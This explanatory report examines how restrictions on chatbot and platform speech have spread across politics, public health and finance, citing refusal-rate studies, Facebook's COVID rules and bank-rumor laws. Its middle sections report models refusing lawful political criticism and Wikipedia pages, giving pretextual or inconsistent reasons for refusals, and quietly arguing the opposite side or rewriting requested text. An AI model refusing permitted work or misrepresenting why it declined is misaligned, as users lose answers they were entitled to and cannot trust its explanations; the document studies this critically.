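| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
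| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Only the two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, refused to set out the arguments for a view. All of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

The eight models in the second test together refused about 17% of the prompts. Comparing that with the first test's 41% exaggerates the drop, because the second test added Meta, Mistral and xAI, whose models answered almost everything. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies in both tests, refusals fell from about 49% to 19%.

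Even those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts were different. The first round also used free web chatbots, while the second used the programming interfaces (APIs) for software developers to test the models that paying customers get by default. The interface probably made little difference, since the researchers repeated 12 prompts per model by hand in the chat windows and got similar refusal rates. But they used so few prompts, and sent each only once, that OpenAI's rise from 71% to 80% could be due to chance, though the changes at Anthropic and Google are too large for that.

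Some companies loosened their models on purpose. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Meta's report that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The companies' written rules on hate speech and disinformation mostly remained vague. This suggests that a company with vague rules can loosen or tighten its restrictions without changing the text.

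SpeechMap tracks such changes as companies release new models. A developer created it to compare how models handle subjects such as political criticism and protest, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* (2025). Models from xAI usually scored above 90%, but Grok 4 Fast scored about 78%. After SpeechMap published this result, xAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions it adds to conversations) and asked for another test. The score rose to 94.1% for the reasoning version and 97.9% for the non-reasoning version. A company can therefore change how often a model refuses without training a new one, so a test result may be out of date within weeks.

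SpeechMap uses another AI model to judge the answers. It later replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which cut the cost of judging each model from $9.91 to $0.66. An xAI model was now grading xAI's competitors, but it doesn't seem to have favored xAI. When the new judge regraded old answers, the main score hardly changed for most models, and Mistral then overtook xAI at the top of the ranking.

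### Three months of monitoring

For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran the same test every two weeks from July to September 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 were subjects heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They then told GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and, after its release in August, GPT-5 to repeat each page.

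They chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so a refusal is probably a reaction to the subject. Because the text stayed the same, the results show when a model's behavior changed, but not how often ordinary users are refused, since few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia page. Anyone who is refused can still read the page on Wikipedia.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Almost all of this difference may come from GPT-5 refusing less often to repeat long texts, rather than from more openness about social issues. The stated reason was page length for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%.

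Length may also have often been an excuse. GPT-4.1 called it impractical to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Models gave other doubtful reasons. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licenses allow copying. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", which names people accused of sexual misconduct, on the grounds that the allegations could be defamatory. Dai and colleagues don't treat these explanations as the true causes, since a model may just have learned to attach such sentences to refusals.

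The average refusal rate was low, but refusals rose sharply on a few topics. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the pages on abortion, after refusing none before. GPT-4.1 reached 30% on abortion about a week later. Each topic had only about ten pages, so each jump involved two to four pages.

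The researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each to see whether chance could explain the refusals on abortion. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. It never refused "Skilled worker", which they included for comparison.

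The repeated tests show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages in September, but they are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had run the pages 100 times in August. The cause is also unknown. OpenAI announced no new policy on abortion pills. Texas legislators passed a bill against the pills on September 3, and Dai and colleagues mention the coincidence but acknowledge that any link is speculation.

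A model can refuse every page on a subject and still have a low average refusal rate. At GPT-5's average of 1.2%, a model could refuse every page on three topics and repeat all the others. DeepSeek came close to this pattern. In English, it refused about 2.5% of all pages, less than GPT-4.1 did, but about 31% of those on topics censored in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the pages on those topics. The refused pages can also change while the average stays low. GPT-5 refused about 37 pages in a typical round, but there were 62 that it refused in some rounds and repeated in others.

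### Questions about challenged books

Models rarely refuse to discuss books that Americans have tried to remove from libraries. In February 2026, Yu, Knox and Wang asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books for *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026). Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, often over sex, race, or gay and transgender characters, and the other half had no recorded complaints. Of the 40,800 answers, 30 (0.07%) were refusals.

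The models did warn readers more often about the challenged books. Cautionary phrases such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about them and in 33.3% of answers about the others. Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusing to warning. But they tested the models only once and have no earlier results to show that models used to refuse such questions.

Their count of warnings is also hard to interpret, because software searched the answers for set phrases. An answer that only reported parents' objections to a book's explicit scenes could count as a warning. The largest gap between the two groups of books, 19 percentage points, came from a request for a library catalog note on why people had challenged the book, which is difficult to write without using some of those phrases. When the researchers asked for a plot summary, the gap was 2.7 points.

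The gap was 13.5 points when the user claimed to be a parent deciding whether a 14-year-old should read the book. A parent asking that probably wants to know about sexual content, so a warning is useful in the answer. A warning restricts discussion only if it replaces information or discourages people who didn't need the warning, and the study's software couldn't detect either.

### Criticism of repressive governments

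The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the best evidence that models still restrict lawful political speech. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta funds it through a trust. In March 2026, the Board's researchers tested ten models from six companies, including one Meta model.

The researchers chose five countries that actively punish people for criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as a ruling party, and the government as a whole. They asked every model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, and repeated each request five times. They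 sent the requests from Australia and switched off the optional safety filters of the cloud services that hosted the models.

A classifier then sorted the answers into refusals and completed requests, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive countries. The difference varied greatly between models. These are the rates that the Board's report discusses for eight of the ten:

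| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A low average refusal rate can hide a restriction on particular subjects, as it does with Meta's Llama 4. The model answered 95% of the prompts in the 2025 test, and Meta reported a refusal rate below 2% on debated topics. But Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping and all five for one criticizing the king of Thailand.

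Some models also cited rules that they did not apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for a flyer against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king, and sometimes explained that it didn't write such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

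The models were more reluctant to discuss the restrictive countries only when asked for political criticism. When the researchers asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether to support a government, the models declined 41% of requests for both groups of countries. They refused nearly all requests to justify or satirize violence, at similar rates for both groups.

Whether repressive laws caused this is much less certain. Suzor, a member of the Board who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. The report itself is more careful, concluding that the test cannot establish the cause, which might be bias in the training data, a side effect of safety training, a deliberate restriction, or a combination of these.

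Concern for the user's safety might explain part of the difference. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could assume the user was about to hand out flyers in Riyadh. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for the permissive places. The Oversight Board worries that models might refuse to help people in Brisbane protest against China, which would be legal and much safer, but its researchers didn't test that request. Testing it would help separate concern for the user from reluctance to criticize the government.

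Two other results are hard to explain by law alone. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, perhaps because the models treated its dispute with China as sensitive. The researchers also counted a neutral flyer or poem as a refusal, so a model that wrote something bland about the king of Cambodia may have known little about him rather than deliberately avoided criticism.

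The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study covered only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27. They tested the models only in English, and only once, so the difference may be growing, shrinking or as old as the models. The difference is a serious limit on lawful speech, but nothing in the results connects it to restrictions on weapons, and there is no evidence that it came about through scope creep.

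### What a count of refusals misses

A model can answer a request without doing what the user asked. Alongside their own test, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published one by Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University. Greene and Shapiro had AI models turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 questions, then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each. None of the models refused any request. But when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a post against funding public broadcasting, for instance, DeepSeek called it "a lifeline for education and culture".

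The classifier that identified each post's position matched human judgments only 89% of the time, so some of these reversals may be classification errors. But the same classifier found that Gemini reversed the position in only 3% of such posts, so errors are unlikely to explain most of the 22%. Some reversals were also harmless, such as those on whether event organizers should put safety first, because few people need a post arguing against that.

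The monitoring study found similar evasions. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed. Dai and colleagues left such answers out of their refusal rates because they were hard to detect automatically. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial, safer answers where earlier models would have refused, so some of the fall in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may come from partial answers replacing refusals, without the model withholding less information.

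Refusal rates also don't measure the content of the opinions that models give. In the Oversight Board's test, the DeepSeek models almost never declined to give an opinion, but all 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave about China's leaders and institutions favored them. Claude Opus 4.1 usually declined to give opinions about any government. It would therefore look far more restrictive in a count of refusals, although declining to tell users whom to support is a reasonable way to stay neutral.

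Fallbacks are even easier to miss. In June 2026, Fable 5 passed biology questions to Opus 4.8. A count of refusals would have recorded no restriction, because users still got answers. The political tests would also have missed the filter, because none of their prompts were about ordinary biology. To detect such a filter, a test has to include subjects close to the restricted one, and record which model wrote each answer and whether the answer did what the user asked.

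## How have restrictions reached public health?

Companies and governments restrict talk about health for three separate reasons: to prevent weapons, false beliefs and bad personal advice. Discussion of vaccines can raise all three concerns. A question about how scientists weaken a live virus may trigger a weapons filter, which restricts part of a *subject*. A post claiming that vaccines cause autism may break a misinformation rule, which restricts a *claim* but leaves the subject open. Someone who asks whether to skip a vaccine because of a heart condition wants medical advice, a *service* that licensing rules restrict without restricting the facts behind it.

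The three kinds of rule also widen in different ways. A weapons filter can spread to related questions, as Fable 5's did when it blocked questions about hay fever. A list of banned claims grows when someone adds to it. A rule about services widens when officials or companies start treating ordinary information as professional advice.

### The growth of Facebook's list

The best-documented rules against false health claims come from social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before 2020, Facebook removed a false health claim only when local experts warned that a specific post could contribute to imminent physical harm. Its parent company, Meta (2022), told the Oversight Board of two temporary exceptions in 2019. It removed falsehoods about the polio vaccine in Pakistan after deadly attacks on health workers, and nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a measles outbreak.

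On January 28, 2020, the company adopted a general rule for emergencies. It would remove a claim worldwide if there was a public health emergency, health authorities called the claim false, and they said it could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. One early target was the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*, recorded several of the later changes in dated notes:

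| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Facebook bans false claims about coronavirus cures, prevention and access to care |
| December 2020 | It adds false claims about COVID-19 vaccines |
| February 2021 | It adds false claims about vaccines in general, and the claim that the virus is man-made |
| May 2021 | It allows the man-made claim again |
| June 2022 | The list stands at 80 claims |
| June 2023 | The rules end, except in countries with a declared emergency |

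Much of this growth fit the original reason for the restrictions. Experts had warned Meta early on that falsehoods could lead people to refuse an eventual vaccine, so restricting false claims about the vaccines once they existed was consistent. MPR News' *Facebook bans debunked claims about COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) gives the example of a claim that the vaccines contained microchips. The February 2021 additions went further, because a false claim about an older vaccine might reduce trust in the new ones but has a much weaker link to the pandemic.

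Facebook's list seems to have grown partly because of a demand for clearer rules. The Oversight Board had just overturned the company's removal of a post about French health policy and called its standard "inappropriately vague". Nieman Lab (2021) read the February announcement as an attempt to clarify the rules. Users learn much more from a list than from a phrase such as "harmful misinformation", but a list is also easy to extend one claim at a time.

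### The ban on calling the virus man-made

Facebook's ban on the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" lasted from February 8 to May 26, 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that the company lifted it as President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origins. Eighteen respected scientists had called for a deeper investigation. The World Health Organization (WHO) had said a laboratory origin was very unlikely, but outside scientists argued that it lacked enough access and data to judge.

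The ban was faulty under Facebook's own rule because nobody had established that the claim was false, and it's hard to see how believing it would put someone in imminent physical danger. Meta later listed the types of falsehood that health experts had advised it to focus on: false cures, discouragement of treatment, bad prevention advice, and false information about health services or the spread of an outbreak. The list does not include the origin of the virus. A civil-rights group told the Oversight Board that people were scapegoating Asian Americans for the virus's arrival in the United States. That harm was real, but the rule was meant to prevent a different one. The ban is therefore a clear, though brief, case of scope creep.

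Taken literally, the ban on claims that the virus was man-made did not cover every theory of a laboratory origin, because a natural virus can escape from a laboratory that is studying it. Reviewers handling millions of posts may not have noticed the difference.

Meta also had to change its position on a claim about COVID-19's mortality rate, according to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an April 2023 opinion. That made only two reversals on a list of about 80 claims, but Meta had not asked the health authorities again whether the others were still false and dangerous, so nobody knows how many more it should have dropped. The public list also had no record of changes, so users could not see when Meta had added or removed a claim.

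### The case for the rules at the time

In January 2020, health experts told Meta that the COVID-19 virus was highly contagious, killed about 2% of known patients and had no treatment. Reliable information was scarce, and people who believed in a false cure could suffer themselves and infect others. The Oversight Board concluded that removing dangerous falsehoods was proportionate during the emergency. It still supported removal in 2023, when the WHO was reporting more than 170,000 deaths in eight weeks and many poorer countries had vaccinated few people.

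The Board also found the milder alternatives weak. Outside fact-checkers never reviewed the vast majority of posts in their queue, and they were not allowed to check politicians, some of whom were prominent sources of misinformation. Meta's research found that neutral labels linking to official information had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared misinformation. Moving posts lower in people's feeds had an uncertain effect, because users who followed many anti-vaccine groups would probably still see them.

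The rules made exceptions for jokes, personal experience, criticism of policy and questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?". They were still difficult to apply accurately. Meta once asked a health authority about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority said there was no evidence for this, but noted reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in young men. A reviewer would therefore have to remove a post claiming that the vaccines cause heart attacks but leave up a very similar one about heart inflammation.

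Meta removed 27 million posts under the rules between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, after appeals. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity and many users never appeal. The benefit of the removals is also uncertain. Experts told the Board that misinformation on the platform fell substantially after the removals began, but they lacked the data to show clearly how well removal worked. Fewer false posts also may not mean that more people got vaccinated.

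### How the companies withdrew their rules

Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on November 23, 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. GBH's *Twitter will no longer enforce its COVID misinformation policy* (2022) reported that users discovered the change from one sentence added to the online rules, and that public health experts feared it would discourage vaccination. The virus was still spreading, and the change seems to have had more to do with Musk's views than with new medical evidence.

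Meta's COVID-19 misinformation rules applied only during a public health emergency. In June 2023, after the WHO lifted its global declaration, Meta announced in an update to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022) that the rules would apply only in countries that still had their own declaration. Meta had earlier told the Oversight Board that separate rules for each country weren't feasible.

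YouTube took the longest to drop its COVID-19 rules. It loosened them in stages and had retired the last separate ones by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, said that people banned under the old rules could return. CBS News notes that COVID-19 claims now fall under YouTube's broader policy on medical misinformation, so some restriction remains.

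### The dispute over government pressure

Critics of these rules argue that the Biden administration forced them on the companies. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued federal officials, and a district court found evidence of what it called "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign". The court issued an order limiting officials' contact with the platforms, which the Supreme Court ended in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown a likely future injury that the officials would cause and a court order could prevent. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.

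According to the ruling's official summary, reproduced in *Murthy v. Missouri Revisions* (2024), the government "played a role" in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but the platforms also had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. Justice Barrett pointed out in the majority opinion that they had moderated similar content long before the contacts in question, SCOTUSblog reports. Justice Alito (2024) dissented with two colleagues in *Murthy v. Missouri* and repeated the district court's description of a censorship campaign.

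There is also a case for letting officials talk to platforms, because a health agency often learns of a dangerous fake cure before a technology company does. The privacy group EPIC noted in *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that the ruling left officials free to tell platforms about misinformation campaigns that endanger public health. But it is hard to separate a warning from a threat, since a company that fears new regulation may treat a polite request as an order.

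In September 2025 Alphabet's lawyers told a congressional committee in a letter that senior Biden officials had pressed the company over content that broke none of its rules. *'UNACCEPTABLE': Google Blasts Biden Admin Speech Policies* (Caldwell, 2025) presented the letter as a revelation. The committee's senior Democrat, Raskin (2025), replied that none of 20 Alphabet employees the committee had interviewed testified to coercion or undue pressure. He added that YouTube had settled a lawsuit by President Trump for $24.5 million within days of the letter.

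The employees' testimony deserves more weight than the letter, which was unsworn, because they risked prosecution if they lied to Congress. Still, several said only that they could not recall any coercion, and Raskin chose which answers to quote. Both accounts may be true, because officials can press a company hard without threatening it. YouTube banned false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020 and Facebook did so in December, both before Biden took office. Pressure from his administration therefore did not create those rules, contrary to the simplest version of the critics' argument, but it could have affected how the companies enforced or extended them.

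The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the decree bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening to punish platforms for leaving up protected speech. Officials may still share information and call a post wrong. Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media* reports that the decree lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' accounts, though the encyclopedia describes it as permanent. The decree names five social media platforms and no AI companies, so it would not stop an official from threatening a chatbot developer.

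### What chatbot policies say about false health claims

Unlike Facebook's approach, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, include no rule on health misinformation. They ban deceit, fraud and scams, so using ChatGPT to sell a fake cancer cure would break them, but asking it for the arguments against a vaccine would not. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids misleading claims about harmful health practices if the user's purpose is to deceive, but like OpenAI's, it has no list of banned claims.

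Chatbot companies have less need for such a list. A social media company has to decide what to do with a false post that other people will see. A chatbot can discuss a false claim and explain why it is wrong, which gives the user more information. A model that disagrees with a user about vaccines and autism restricts the topic only if it also refuses to describe the evidence or the other side's argument.

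AI models may not answer openly even when no written rule restricts a topic, and most tests of refusals so far have focused on politics. Asking models the same questions about vaccines, masks and drug side effects at intervals would show whether their answers on health are changing.

### OpenAI's rule on medical advice

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI merged its policies for different products into one list. The new list banned "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The betting company Kalshi then falsely posted that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that "Model behavior remains unchanged", according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air, No ChatGPT Health or Legal Information Ban*.

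The older policy already had a similar rule. As quoted by Kashmir Reader, it warned against giving others tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the user disclosed the AI's involvement and limits. The October version dropped the disclosure requirement and no longer named financial advice. It also no longer mentioned other people, so someone could read it as forbidding patients to ask about their own symptoms, even though ChatGPT continued to answer such questions.

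OpenAI has since removed that ambiguity. The November 2026 policy applies the rule only to people who build or offer AI tools for advising others, and it still requires a licensed professional's involvement. It also forbids suggesting that the AI has professional credentials. The rule now clearly excludes a patient who asks about a rash but covers a start-up that sells automated diagnoses. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), doesn't mention this narrowing.

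The October rule was mainly about legal liability. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for medical advice, and that OpenAI had worded the rule to try to limit its responsibility for the answers. OpenAI therefore restricted a service in its written policy without changing what its model said. Such a rule directly keeps little information from patients, but it could deter a clinic or charity from building a useful tool, since the organization would have to pay a professional to take part.

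There is evidence that chatbot advice can do harm. In 2025 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the case of a man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised. A warning would have helped him more than a refusal to discuss salt. In November 2025, a few days after OpenAI's announcement, seven lawsuits in California accused the company of wrongful death, assisted suicide and other harms, according to Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*. These allegations concern much more serious injuries than the bromide poisoning.

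Harm from chatbots refusing health questions is harder to document, because a patient who never learns that a symptom is urgent doesn't appear in a case report about a chatbot. The harm could still be large, since about one in six people use ChatGPT for health guidance each month, according to a summary in Ground News' *Don't worry, ChatGPT can still answer your health questions*. Without ChatGPT, some of them would see a doctor, but others would search the web or do nothing.

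### Laws on therapy and licensed professions

Several American states have gone further than the companies. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. It bans anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or conduct therapy with a client. Nevada passed a similar ban that year.

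The Illinois law restricts therapy services. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a chatbot may explain what depression is or describe breathing exercises for panic. Long personal conversations are harder to classify. If a user talks to a general chatbot about grief every night, and the chatbot responds much as a counselor would, the company may not know whether it is offering therapy. The company's safest response would be to make the chatbot less willing to discuss grief.

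Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions (chatbots designed for lasting personal relationships) to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The companies must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. These duties add information to conversations without restricting what the chatbots may discuss.

A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025, S7263, carries more risk of scope creep. It would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive answers that would count as unlicensed practice of medicine, law or certain other professions if a person gave them. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not remove the liability. In principle this is still a limit on a service, because a person may explain how a drug works without a medical license. But the line between explaining a drug and advising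 a patient is often unclear. The company could be sued for giving a bad answer but not for withholding a helpful one, so it might well restrict the whole subject.

A narrower California rule took effect in 2026. It forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. The rule targets only that false claim and still lets chatbots answer medical questions, so it has little potential to expand to restrict ordinary health information.

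Supporters of the stricter laws argue that therapists have training, duties of confidentiality and a license they can lose, and a chatbot has none of these. A person in crisis is also poorly placed to judge bad advice. But Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many people can't afford therapy or are afraid to seek it. She cites at least 30 users of the companion app Replika who said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These are anecdotes, as she acknowledges, and can't show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they encourage. Still, lawmakers who consider only the tragedies overlook people like these users.

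### Routing emotional conversations to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some ChatGPT conversations from the model the user had chosen to a slower reasoning model when its system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said the reasoning model followed its safety guidelines more consistently. It announced the change a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

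This switch sends the user to a model that OpenAI considers better at handling the subject, whereas Anthropic's biology fallback sends the user to a weaker one. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people, and even a modest improvement could help many of them.

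Many users objected to ChatGPT switching them from GPT-4o to another model when they were upset. Some had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth and found the other model colder. OpenAI said the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked, but a distressed person may not think to ask. The switch doesn't restrict any claim or subject if the second model discusses the problem as fully as GPT-4o would, but the user loses an answer if it mostly gives a helpline number. Comparing the two models' replies to the same messages would show which happens.

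### Whether any of these rules grew out of weapons rules

The dates make it very unlikely that rules on biological weapons led to the other restrictions. Facebook started removing whole categories of health claims in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had all withdrawn their separate COVID-19 rules, at least in the United States, before Anthropic activated its first special safeguards on weapons in May 2025.

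OpenAI's rule on professional advice also predates its first framework for catastrophic dangers. The company added specific guidance on "high risk" industries in February 2023, according to the change log in its usage policies, and published the framework ten months later. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused more requests about dangerous biology than its predecessor, while the rule on medical advice became narrower. The state laws have a separate origin in the licensing of doctors and therapists, which began long before computers.

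The pandemic rules grew out of earlier health rules, not from weapons rules. Facebook first removed single posts, then nine hoaxes in Samoa, then coronavirus falsehoods worldwide, and later claims about vaccines in general and the origin of the virus. Each step had a precedent in the one before, as a slippery-slope argument would predict. Weapons rules have reached health more directly, through filters such as Fable 5's that block medical questions resembling dangerous ones.

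## How have restrictions reached finance?

A bank can fail because enough of its customers believe it will. An official who wanted to restrict what chatbots say about banks could therefore point to a real danger, one that even accurate answers might increase. Governments recognized this danger long before chatbots existed, and some made it a crime to spread rumors about banks.

### How belief can break a bank

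The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the mechanism in 1983. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but lends most of their money out for years. If it needs cash quickly, it has to sell its loans for less than they would eventually bring in.

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000. It will collect $8,800 from the borrowers if it waits, but would get only $5,000 by selling all the loans today. What a patient depositor receives then depends on how many others withdraw:

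| Depositors who withdraw $100 now | Share of loans the bank must sell | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | $110 |
| 50 | 60% | About $70 |
| 70 | All | Nothing |

A depositor who expects 20 withdrawals should wait for $110 rather than take $100 now, while one who expects 50 should withdraw at once. Either expectation can come true if enough people share it, even though the loans are equally good either way. A false rumor that half the customers are leaving can therefore make itself true, and an accurate news story about a line outside a branch can do the same damage.

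Deposit insurance weakens this mechanism because insured customers have little to lose by waiting. The danger is greatest for banks with many deposits above the insured limit, such as Silicon Valley Bank, which had also lost money on its investments. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in March 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

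*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* examined Twitter's role in that episode. Banks with high exposure to Twitter beforehand lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. Heavy attention on Twitter also predicted losses over the next few hours, but a negative tone did not make the runs worse. Some of that attention may have been a response to bad news that would have hurt the banks anyway. Still, the result suggests a filter on negative remarks about banks could miss much of what spreads a run.

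### Laws against bank rumors

After published statements set off or worsened several bank runs in the panic of 1907, the American Bankers Association drafted a model law against false rumors about banks. Congress did not pass it, but many states did. California's 1917 version carried a penalty of up to a year in jail for passing on an untrue "statement or rumor" that reflected badly on a bank's finances.

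The California Court of Appeal declared that law unconstitutional in *Summit Bank v. Rogers* (2012). Robert Rogers, a former senior employee of a bank in Oakland, had posted anonymously on Craigslist that regulators were looking at the bank and that customers should move their accounts. The bank sued for defamation and argued that the posts were also criminal.

The court found that the law didn't clearly require speakers to know, or recklessly ignore, that their statement was false, so someone could go to jail for repeating a rumor in good faith. The law was also so vague that the safest course was to say nothing about banks. The bank and a bankers' association argued that courts should be especially protective of banks while many were failing. The court replied that the public needed more freedom to discuss banks at such a time. It accepted that preventing bank runs is a legitimate aim,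 and left open whether a carefully written law could be upheld.

Other states' laws differ in how much they protect honest speakers. N.Y. Banking Law's *False statements or rumors as to banking institutions* has almost the same wording as California's, so it is open to the same objections, although a California ruling doesn't bind New York's courts. The Iowa Code's *False statements concerning state banks* (2018) requires prosecutors to show malice or an intent to deceive. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Derogatory Statements About Banks Act* (2023) requires malice and an intent to affect the bank's standing, but makes the speaker prove that the statement was true. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Willfully and maliciously making derogatory reports* (2012) could cover a true statement if someone made it maliciously and it affected a bank's solvency.

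The blog post *Bank Runs and Social Media* quotes the law professor Eric Spitler as saying that some states have repealed their laws in recent years. These restrictions were broad from the start, and courts or legislatures in several places later cut them back.

### Laws against market manipulation

Rules against market manipulation protect the prices of shares, bonds and similar investments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers anyone who spreads information, including rumors, that gives misleading signals about such an investment. The person must have known, or "ought to have known", that the information was false or misleading, so a careless speaker can break the rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

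An honest opinion can also count as manipulation under this regulation. Suppose an investor bets that a bank's shares will fall, criticizes the bank in the media without disclosing the bet, and profits when the price drops. The investor has broken the rule even if every criticism was fair. The European Union (2024) requires authorities to take press freedom into account when they assess journalism and other expression in the media, unless the speaker profits from the information or intends to mislead the market.

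In the United States, the main rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. Courts require an intent to deceive, though most also accept recklessness. On both sides of the Atlantic, then, an analyst with no hidden interest can publish an accurate and damaging account of a bank's losses.

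### What chatbot policies cover

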